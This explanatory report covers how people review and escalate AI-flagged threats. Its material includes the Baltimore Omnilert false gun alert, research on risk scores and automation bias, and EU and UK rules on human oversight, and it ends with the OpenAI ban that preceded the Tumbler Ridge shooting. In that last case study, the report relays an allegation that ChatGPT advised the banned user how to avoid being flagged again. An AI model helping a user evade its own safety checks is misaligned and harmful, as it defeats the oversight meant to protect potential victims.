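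The district's rules let trained safety staff validate or cancel an alert. Other people received alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that fifteen people had received this alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. According to the inspector general, someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal said they noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds.

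So the process failed at the cancellation. The district sent it, but nothing in the published findings suggests that anyone checked whether the principal had read it. Under the rules, administrators were also supposed to take concerns to the central safety office. The principal reported trying to reach safety staff, which suggests that the escalation path had no good default for an unanswered call. The precinct sent officers without learning that the district had closed the alert, though ten people in the same police force had received it.

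Four students sued in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on the claim, but overriding the cancellation would be a different failure from missing it. The complaint also says that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer, who forwarded it to the police, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. If so, the officers had an image that could not update to show that the alert was over. A link to a live page could have shown "cancelled" to everyone who opened it.

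The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app so everyone sees the same thing, and training twice a year. Training is probably the weakest of these, because even a well-trained person can miss a text while looking at what seems to be a gun.

The district could also wait until the review is over to notify people who aren't part of it. Fewer than 1 percent of its alerts needed the police, so principals would then rarely see a false one. In a real shooting, though, a principal notified two minutes later would have two minutes less to lock the doors. The district might reasonably keep the early notice, but the message should then say that the review is still going on and that recipients must not call the police separately unless they see a danger themselves.

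Reviewers can cancel a true alert by mistake, so someone with new information should be able to reopen it by contacting the people who closed it. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which is too strict.

### What structure does for judgement

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing whole escalation paths. The argument for time limits, defaults and confirmed cancellations rests on incidents like these, which became known because something went wrong or nearly did. The evidence on how people at each level should judge a case is better.

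Psychologists distinguish three ways to assess whether someone will be violent. In *unstructured judgement*, an expert considers whatever seems relevant and gives an opinion. An *actuarial* tool adds up points for fixed items, such as earlier convictions, and uses a formula to turn the total into an estimate of risk. In *structured professional judgement*, the assessor also rates a fixed list of items but then decides the overall risk without a formula.

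Formulas usually predict somewhat better than people do. In a 2000 review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, William Grove and colleagues found them about 10 percent more accurate on average. In 2009, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon compared methods of predicting new sexual offences. The ratings of people who reoffended and people who didn't differed by 0.67 standard deviations with actuarial tools, 0.46 with structured professional judgement and 0.42 with unstructured judgement. So giving assessors a list of items to consider, without a formula for combining them, added very little in that field. In the few studies where assessors could adjust a tool's result, their adjustments made it less accurate.

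Even good tools for predicting violence raise many false alarms. In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed results for almost 25,000 people, about 24 percent of whom went on to offend. Typically, 41 percent of the people a tool marked as likely to be violent were violent later. The same tools would be right far less often on the platform's flags, because so few of those flags are true. They also rely on information a platform doesn't have, such as criminal records and psychiatric history.

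Trials have had mixed results on whether structured assessment prevents violence. Christoph Abderhalden and colleagues had nurses on Swiss psychiatric wards rate new patients on a short checklist, and reported in 2008 that severe attacks fell by 41 percent. Nienke Troquete and colleagues found no such benefit in a Dutch trial of structured assessment among forensic outpatients, published in 2013. The checklist may have helped on the wards because nurses used it every day and could act immediately.

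The trial most similar to handling a flagged threat took place in 40 Virginia schools. Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2012) trained staff in half of them to follow a decision tree when a student made a threat. Staff first worked out whether the threat was a passing outburst that an explanation or apology could resolve, and escalated it only if it wasn't. Students who made threats in the trained schools had about four times the odds of getting counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension, compared with those in the other schools. The trial shows that a written path can change how adults respond to a threat. Attacks are far too rare for a trial of 40 schools to show whether the path prevented them.

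In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a more general method. A group chooses in advance the separate questions that matter, assesses each one on its own evidence, and discusses the overall verdict only at the end. This is meant to stop an early impression from colouring the later assessments. Kahneman tried something similar in the 1950s, when he had Israeli army interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time. The scores predicted soldiers' performance better than the interviewers' earlier overall impressions had. An overall impression also predicted performance well if the interviewer formed it after the scoring.

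Most of the support for this method comes from research on job interviews, and nobody has tested it on flagged threats, but it is easy to try. A specialist could rate the target, the time, the means, any preparation and any innocent explanation before estimating the chance that a threat is real. A specialist who started with an overall impression of the school chat might assume that the football match also explained the question about the side door.

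### Delay, shared responsibility and passing everything up

Every extra level takes time, and an attacker may act while people are still checking. Whether a check is worth the wait depends on how likely the case is to be true and how soon an attack might come. Let p be the probability that the case is true, c the chance that the check clears a harmless person, and h the chance that a real attacker strikes during the wait. Waiting is better than an immediate referral when

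(1 − p) × c × C_FP > p × h × C_FN

The platform scores the harm of a wrongful referral as 50 and of a missed attacker as 200. A typical flag that one reviewer has confirmed has a 24.5 percent chance of being true. If an hour's check would clear half of the harmless people, it is worth waiting unless the chance that a real attacker would act within that hour is above 39 percent. If extra readers raised the chance that the flag is true to 77 percent, the most they could achieve, that limit would drop to about 4 percent. The formula favors waiting because it assumes that the check never clears a real attacker. Even so, the results support the usual design, in which ordinary cases go through every level and a strong, imminent threat goes straight to the person who can act.

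Another objection is that the more people see a case, the less any of them feels responsible for it. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in 1968 by letting students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the apparent seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The experiment was controlled, but the participants were strangers with no assigned roles.

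Every case should have one named owner at a time, who remains responsible until the next person accepts it. Sending a message doesn't count as handing the case over. One person can still assess a threat while another responds to it. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating those jobs for missile attacks, but admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question.

Junior staff may also protect themselves by escalating everything. Suppose the platform's reviewer passed on all 90 true flags and half of the 5,000 false ones. The next level would receive 2,590 cases instead of 331, and only 3.5 percent would be true. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 648 hours instead of 83. People with that much to read would start to skim, and the first level would have achieved little.

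The next level should be able to send back any case if the reviewer doesn't name a missing fact or ask for permission to act. This is a better remedy than limiting the number of escalations, because a reviewer who had reached the limit might not escalate a real threat. But sending cases back won't work if managers still punish reviewers for good-faith rejections that turn out to be wrong.

### A model path for a flagged threat

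The time limits here are a starting point for the platform, which should adjust them after practice runs.

| Level | What it adds | When the case moves up | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A reading of the whole conversation | The answer is "yes" or "can't tell", or the score is 0.95 or above | End of shift | The next shift takes it first |
| Researcher | The fact that the reviewer said was missing | Always, with the fact or "not found" | 1 hour | It moves up marked "not found" |
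| Second reader | A verdict made without seeing the reviewer's | The reader confirms the threat, or a third reader does after a disagreement | 1 hour | Another reader on duty takes it |
| Threat specialist | Separate ratings, then an overall estimate | The estimate is 20 percent or more | 2 hours | The on-call deputy takes it |
| Decision authority | The power to call the police | | 1 hour | A named deputy decides, then the specialist |

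Four rules apply at every level:

- **Emergencies:** If a message names a target and a time within 24 hours, whoever sees it phones the specialist and the decision authority immediately. The other checks continue in the meantime.
- **Ownership:** The case has one live page, which names its current owner and shows its status. Nobody forwards screenshots, and anyone about to act checks the page first.
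- **Dissent:** Anyone may send a closed case, with a reason, to a specialist who hasn't worked on it. This reopens the review but authorises nothing else.
- **Cancellation:** Everyone who received the case must confirm that they have seen the cancellation. The owner phones anyone who hasn't done so within ten minutes. If the police have the case, the owner phones their dispatcher and asks for confirmation that the officers on their way know.

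Suppose the message about Friday arrives on a Tuesday. The reviewer answers "can't tell" and asks why the writer wants to know when the side door is locked. Because the message mentions a day, the reviewer also warns the decision authority's deputy that a case may be coming.

The researcher finds an older message in which the team agrees to fetch its kit from the sports hall before the match. The second reader sees that message but not the reviewer's verdict, and answers "no". A third reader sees the same facts and agrees, so the case closes without reaching the specialist.

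The owner sends the cancellation, and the deputy confirms it. The owner asks whether the deputy told anyone else. The deputy had mentioned the case to a colleague who deals with the police. Her name isn't on the page, so the owner phones her too.

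## What the decision authority must know, and what the law requires

In the platform's escalation path, the decision authority has an hour to decide whether to call the police, using a file that contains a score, the readers' verdicts and a specialist's estimate. Hardly anyone has studied people who make this decision at online platforms. The evidence is much better on American judges, who often see a computed risk score when they decide whether to jail someone.

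### How people use a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave a judge's task to 554 people recruited online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so Green and Chen knew the outcomes. Some participants also saw a statistical model's prediction.

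| | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The model helped, but people would have done better by copying it. None of these accuracy scores is impressive, because answering 50 percent every time would score 0.75. About 30 percent of the released defendants in the full court records missed court or were arrested. If the defendants in the experiment were typical, answering 30 percent every time would have scored about 0.79, slightly more than people scored with the model's help.

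People who saw the model's figure gave a different one 59 percent of the time, and this made their forecasts worse overall. They gave a higher figure than the model in 30 percent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 percent of those about white defendants. Green and Chen traced this gap to facts such as earlier arrests, which participants held against a defendant even though the model's figure already accounted for them. The radiologists who treated an AI's estimate as independent of the X-ray made a similar mistake.

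Participants also couldn't tell how well they or the model were doing. Those who were more confident did worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy had no clear link to how accurate it had been on the defendants they had seen.

The participants were laypeople who knew only the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and sex. They had no case context to add, so whenever they departed from the model, they were assuming that they could weigh the same facts better. A judge may learn something in court that the model never had, as Allegheny's hotline workers did from the phone call. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overrides based on new facts.

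### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky changed its advice to judges without changing the risk score. Court staff answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each defendant and added up the points. Judges saw only whether the total was low, moderate or high (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Just before the law, about 90 percent of cases were in those two groups, and judges set no money bail in only 32 percent of them.

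Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that these lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law required them to consider it. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

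Judges still departed from the advice very often, usually to be harsher. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The actual rise was smaller than the change Albright found, probably because many defendants had been paying bail and going home anyway.

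Albright's explanation is that once the legislature had recommended release, it shared the blame when a release went wrong. This mattered to judges because everyone can see the mistake when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody finds out when they jail someone who would have behaved well. The data fit this account, though judges may also have felt they ought to do what the legislature asked.

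A platform could use the same effect. A written rule that cases below 20 percent don't go to the police would protect a decision authority who declines to refer someone. But a form that arrives with "refer to police" already filled in would make it easier to justify calling the police on harmless people. The file should therefore show the specialist's estimate and reasons before any recommended action.

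In the early 2000s, Virginia gave judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders, hoping to keep the low-risk ones out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The scores therefore affected sentencing, but judges often departed from them, and fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

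Prison time shifted from low scorers to high scorers, and the total stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more and therefore get higher scores. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

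In showing that leniency, the judges were weighing culpability, not misunderstanding the score, which measured only risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict obedience to the score would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether that would have been better depends on the purpose of sentencing.

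Other departures were harder to defend. Racial gaps in sentencing grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

Whether judges are harsher or more lenient than the tool also varies from place to place. Kentucky's judges were harsher than the recommendations, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial of another bail tool that tended to be harsher than the judges. A decision authority therefore can't assume that departing from a score is the more lenient or more cautious choice.

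### Six questions to ask before acting

Suppose a boy tells another user that he will be waiting by the bike sheds on Thursday with a knife. The classifier scores the message 0.97, the readers confirm the flag, and the specialist estimates a 30 percent chance that he means it. It is Monday, so the decision authority has time to ask the people who prepared the file six questions.

| Question | Bad answer | Good answer |
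|---|---|---|
| What was predicted? | "That he's dangerous." | "That the message reads like a threat. The specialist judged separately whether he means it." |
| In which population? | "The vendor tested it on millions of messages." | "Adults writing in English. He seems to be about 15, and we have no figures for teenagers." |
| How many flags of this kind prove true? | "It scored 0.97." | "About 1 in 12 at this score, and perhaps 6 in 10 of those that a reviewer confirms." |
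| What could the reviewers not see? | "They saw everything we have." | "What happened between the boys at school, and whether he owns a knife. We haven't called the school." |
| How does the classifier fail? | "No AI is perfect." | "It often flags lyrics, film quotations and boasts before matches. This is none of those, but it could be a joke between friends." |
| What does each error cost? | "Better safe than sorry." | "A wrongful referral could send armed police to a boy's home. Missing a real attack could cost a life. We count that as four times as bad, so we refer at 20 percent." |

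The bad answers are mostly true, which is why they are easy to accept.

Judges using Kentucky's risk score needed to know that it predicted missed court dates and new arrests of any kind. A judge who took "high risk" to mean "violent" would have misread it, because a defendant got seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and only one for an earlier violent conviction.

Asking about the population often reveals a gap in the data. Green and Chen had court records on 151,461 people charged with serious crimes, but they built their model from the 47,141 who were Black or white and had been released. Nobody knows how the people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. A platform has a similar problem if it learns the truth only about accounts that someone investigated.

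The decision authority needs records to know what share of flags prove true. Green and Chen's participants couldn't judge their model from 25 cases, and a decision authority who rarely hears what happened after a referral has even less evidence. If nobody has kept the figures, the share is unknown, and the decision authority should trust the "confirmed" label less.

The answer about unseen facts should name a specific fact, because someone may be able to establish it before Thursday. The decision authority can use the same list of known classifier errors that reviewers learn in training.

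The cost of each error depends on what the police could actually do. If the boy's account gives no name or location, they may have only half the chance of stopping him. Silence then costs 100 instead of the usual 200, while a wrongful referral still costs 50, and the threshold becomes

50 / (50 + 100) = 33 percent

The specialist's 30 percent estimate is above the usual threshold but below the one that applies here. Finding out which school the user attends could therefore change the decision, even if nobody's opinion of the message changes. A researcher might find the school in his profile in a few minutes, while rereading the message would add very little.

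### What the decision authority can leave to the engineers

The decision authority doesn't need to know what type of model the classifier is, how engineers trained it or how it turns words into a number. Allegheny's workers caught many wrong scores without knowing that the program had a fault. Green and Chen asked participants how familiar they were with machine learning, but sex was the only personal trait they found to be linked with performance.

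More technical detail can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at catching its errors. In other experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, though they helped with the law school questions that Cohen and colleagues used.

The decision authority needs to know which facts went into the score. In a survey cited by Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), only 29 percent of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with their risk tool. A judge who doesn't realise that youth raises the score might take a 19-year-old's high score as a sign of bad character, and then treat his youth as a reason for leniency.

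A list of the classifier's inputs may not be enough. Green and Chen's participants could see all five facts the model used and still counted some of them twice. A plain warning might work better, such as "The score already reflects the word 'knife'. Don't add to it for that reason."

Someone still has to understand the classifier's internals to answer the questions about population and typical errors, but that can be an engineer who writes the answers down in advance. The decision authority only has to recognise a bad answer and refuse to act on it when there is time to get a better one.

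### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
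- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a word that seems to let an organisation escape the rule by having someone click "approve". The EU's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidance they revised in 2018. They wrote that oversight must be more than a token gesture and should come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision" who considers all the relevant data. A manager who signs forty files at the end of the day has the authority but probably hasn't considered the data.

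Green reports that regulators also treat very frequent agreement with the machine as a warning sign. Frequent agreement is a poor test unless one knows how often the machine is right. The platform's reviewer rejects about 93 percent of flags, as a good reviewer should when 98 percent are false. If 95 percent of flags were true, a good reviewer would confirm nearly all of them.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some organisations that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a woman's score, and the bank then refused her a loan. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but it gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

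The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, Article 22 would have left a gap, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

The ruling concerned credit, and courts would still have to decide how far it applies beyond that. But if a platform buys its scores from a vendor, and its reviewers quickly sign off on closing nearly every account that scores above 0.95, the vendor's scoring could count as the decision. The reviewers' signatures might not protect either company.

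In a second credit case, in February 2025, the Court held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation, so handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A decision authority who can answer the six questions is better able to give such an explanation than one who has only the source code.

### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain's 2025 Act replaces Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

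The Act also makes fully automated decisions easier to justify. The old rule prohibited significant ones except in three situations, while the new rule generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Organisations also still cannot make fully automated significant decisions if they rely on the Act's new legal basis for purposes such as detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A platform that used this basis to report threats would still need a person to be meaningfully involved.

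The British definition makes it harder to get around the rule by having someone approve decisions without examining them, but an organisation can now admit that nobody was involved and offer a review afterwards. That review helps only people who learn of the decision and complain. If a platform wrongly reports someone to the police, the review may come after the police have visited their home.

### The EU AI Act

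The AI Act sets separate duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
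- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

An extra rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, such as by comparing a face from a security camera with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be. It also doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do the most harm, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there.

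Two people may not be enough even where the rule applies. Two officers comparing the same pair of images could both repeat the software's mistake, as the contractor did in the Robert Williams case. Article 14 doesn't require either of them to find out where the suspect was when the crime happened.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. When police search recorded footage for a face, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match. Detroit accepted a similar limit on arrests in its settlement with Williams.

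Organisations don't have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
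| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, including to AI systems that aren't high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among staff. The amended version, as quoted by 9am.works, requires them to "support the development of AI literacy" and specifies that they needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that the duty remains mandatory. But an organisation could probably meet it with a general course on AI, which wouldn't teach the decision authority how many of its own flags are true.

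Articles 14 and 26 may not apply to the example platform. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that the police, or someone acting for them, use to assess whether a person will commit a crime. It doesn't clearly include tools that a private company uses to scan its own users' messages. The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant because it bars the platform from deciding a user's complaint about a suspended account solely by automated means.

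That Act also requires a platform to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of anything that creates a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It doesn't set a minimum probability for "suspicion". A platform in the EU therefore can't assume that its own 20 percent threshold is lawful, and should get legal advice before it decides not to report a case it rates at, say, 15 percent.

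### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Green thinks rules like these can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement without defining it. He argues that people can't do the job that any of these policies give them. They follow wrong outputs, override correct ones, and remain prone to automation bias even after training. London police officers, for example, judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

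Green also argues that human oversight makes a bad tool look safe. An agency can praise the algorithm's accuracy when it wants to buy the tool, then point to the human in charge when someone objects. After the arrest of Robert Williams, the companies behind the software blamed the investigation, and so did Detroit's police chief, who had said the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to use the software.

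Green finds the same evasion in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. If judges must reach the same result they would have reached without the score, they have no reason to look at it.

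Much of Green's argument is persuasive, especially the part about blame. But the claim that people usually override algorithms for the worse depends on what counts as worse. Virginia's judges gave up some predictive accuracy to spare young people from prison, and many people would call that good judgement. Green also acknowledges the Allegheny study, where staff caught many errors.

The 96 percent figure isn't decisive either. Nearly all of the example platform's flags are false, but they are still worth reviewing because nobody treats a flag as proof. Detroit's software might have been tolerable as a source of leads if detectives had been required to find independent evidence first. Green wrote before the SCHUFA ruling and the British Act, both of which make it harder to get around the rules with token human involvement.

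The best reply to Green, which he partly makes himself, is that a duty to oversee can be made testable. He wants agencies to run experiments before they adopt a tool, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it. An agency would have to publish evidence that people can oversee the tool and get public approval before using it, then keep monitoring how staff use it.

The legal phrases can be tested in a similar way. An organisation could measure its reviewers' "competence" by how often they reject flags it knows to be false, and their "authority" by whether anyone acts on those rejections. It could test for automation bias by comparing their verdicts on the same cases with and without the flag. Such tests would fit under Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance. But the Act sets no minimum score for human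 reviewers, and a provider might claim that an on-screen warning satisfies the clause on automation bias. The new wording of Article 4 makes compliance even harder to measure.

Time is the simplest thing to check. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that Article 14 assumes reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve, which requires that

number of cases × time needed per case ≤ reviewer hours available

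The platform's queue needs 424 hours of review at five minutes a flag. If the rota provides only 212, reviewers have two and a half minutes a flag, however well trained they are. Naito's paper is theoretical, but a regulator could check the time available per flag from a rota and a log. The paper also shows that if the work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth.

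One of Green's objections is that good oversight would make it harder to oppose a system that shouldn't exist at all, and tests can't resolve that objection. Even if the platform's reviewers passed every test, strangers would read the private messages of about 5,000 harmless people to find 90 true cases. Someone other than the people who run the queue should decide whether that is acceptable.

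## A worked case: the account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over violent content without telling the police.

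An automated system flagged the account and people reviewed it, so the case followed much the same route as a flag in the example platform's queue. OpenAI has admitted some of the facts. Others come from journalists citing unnamed sources, or from lawsuits that no court has decided.

### What happened in June 2025

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company's system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return.

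Reports differ on who decided against a referral to the police. OpenAI first said, according to CP24 (2026), that staff had considered a referral and concluded that the messages didn't warrant one. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated the question and company leaders made the decision. Mint, an Indian newspaper relaying an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that employees thought the user's descriptions of gun violence might signal a real attack and wanted to alert the police.

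The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leaders then refused because the case didn't meet a "higher threshold", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

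If OpenAI's first statement is complete, the people who read the messages misjudged them, and better training for reviewers might help. But training would do nothing if the plaintiffs are right, because then the reviewers judged the messages correctly and whoever made the final decision overruled them.

The public also knows little about the messages. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, Mother Jones later reported that OpenAI had banned the first account for discussing an attack on a famous real shopping mall. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, which is consistent with that report.

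### From the flag to the ban

The classifier correctly flagged the first account, so a missed detection wasn't the reason the police stayed uninformed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many harmless accounts it flagged in the same period, so this one success is little evidence of its accuracy. The second account was a separate failure, and it's unclear whether anything on it ever produced a flag.

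The reviewers could read the conversations, and OpenAI had the user's name, email address and rough location, according to Tom's Hardware. More information was available elsewhere. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that Van Rootselaar had posted a photograph on Reddit of herself with a gun, on her way to hunt. In 2021 her mother had promoted Van Rootselaar's YouTube channel on Facebook, saying it would cover hunting and firearms.

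Someone looking for context on the case might have found these posts and learned that the user had access to guns, but the posts alone would have shown little else. Many teenagers in northern British Columbia hunt, and a photograph of one hunting looks much more sinister to people who know that a shooting followed.

The police, the school and the family were the most likely to know more, but OpenAI couldn't ask them without revealing something about the user. It would have had to disclose some information to find out whether disclosure was justified. A police contact who could check records before anyone decided to send officers would reduce this problem. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, but for passing on referrals quickly, which is too late for this kind of check.

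Company leaders had the authority to refer the account. Mint reports that in the summer of 2025, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to go through about ten cases and decide when OpenAI should call the police. Investigators wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 the company typically made each year. The legal team argued for more user privacy, reportedly in line with the views of chief executive Sam Altman.

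Working through real cases is a sensible way to set criteria, and lawyers belong in that meeting. But a decision about an individual should also involve someone who is trained to assess threats and has no stake in the company's general policy on privacy. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help with difficult cases, which suggests that they hadn't done so before.

If the reports are right, the employees who disagreed were heard and overruled. No published report mentions a way for them to have a new specialist review the closed case, which a good escalation path would provide. Nor does any mention a record of what would change the decision, such as the user's return on a new account. Such a record would have given OpenAI a reason to keep looking for her.

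OpenAI seems to have done nothing further after banning the user. The ban punished a breach of the rules, but it only stopped her from using that account, and OpenAI could no longer monitor her through it. She opened another, where ChatGPT reportedly advised her on how to avoid a second flag. When a company bans someone because they may be violent, it should follow up after the ban.

A separate lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a failure at an earlier step, in which human review restored an account that the company's system had flagged for "mass casualty weapons." If so, the flag probably never reached anyone who could call the police. But restoring the account was the right response if the flag was wrong, so whether the reviewer made a mistake depends on what was in the file.

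### Target, means and timing

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. She didn't quote the old criteria, but they evidently gave these three details a lot of weight.

Reviewers have little room to disagree about these details, which separate planning from anger fairly well. But an organisation that requires all three may miss a real threat, because someone may plan an attack for months without telling a chatbot the date.

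On the example platform, the reviewer confirms 81 true flags and 250 false ones. Suppose 60 percent of the real attackers mention a target, 60 percent a means and 30 percent a time, compared with 20, 30 and 10 percent of the harmless people. Suppose also that mentioning one detail doesn't make the others more likely.

| Whom the platform refers to the police | True cases | Harmless people | Share that are true |
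|---|---|---|---|
| Those who mention all three details | 9 | 1.5 | 85% |
| Those who mention at least two | 41 | 24.5 | 62% |
| Everyone with a confirmed flag | 81 | 250 | 24.5% |

The strict rule leaves out 72 of the 81 attackers whom the reviewer had found. Anyone who checks only the referrals would miss this, because 85 percent of them are correct. Accepting any two details adds 32 true cases and 23 harmless people, so 58 percent of the extra referrals are correct, well above the platform's 20 percent threshold.

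Referring everyone else would be a mistake, since only 15 percent of the remaining flags are true. Reviewers need more facts about those cases first. The shares are invented, and real attackers probably mention several of the details together, which would make the strict rule less harmful than it is in this example.

The platform's emergency rule can still rely on a target and a time, but a reviewer who sees only one shouldn't be reassured by the absence of the other.

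If the report about the mall is correct, Van Rootselaar had named a target. Perhaps she never gave a time, or perhaps the leaders thought she was fantasising. The word "imminent" may have been the bigger obstacle. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so someone using the word in its ordinary sense could have correctly concluded that nothing was imminent and still failed to act on a dangerous person.

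OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, still reserves referrals for an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", although the company no longer expects users to spell out the three details. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. Its reviewers must therefore be reading "imminent" quite loosely, which makes the word about as vague a trigger as "serious threats".

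### The case for restraint

People write about violence to ChatGPT for many reasons, and OpenAI mentions fiction, history, politics, fear and anger. Most of these people have done nothing wrong, but a referral gives the police their name and some very private writing. If users expect referrals, those who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop describing them, and ChatGPT could not steer those users towards help.

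A police visit can also do harm. According to Mint, OpenAI worried about the distress to a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced. The concern is reasonable, because Taki Allen's experience in Baltimore County shows that officers responding to a false alarm may arrive with guns drawn.

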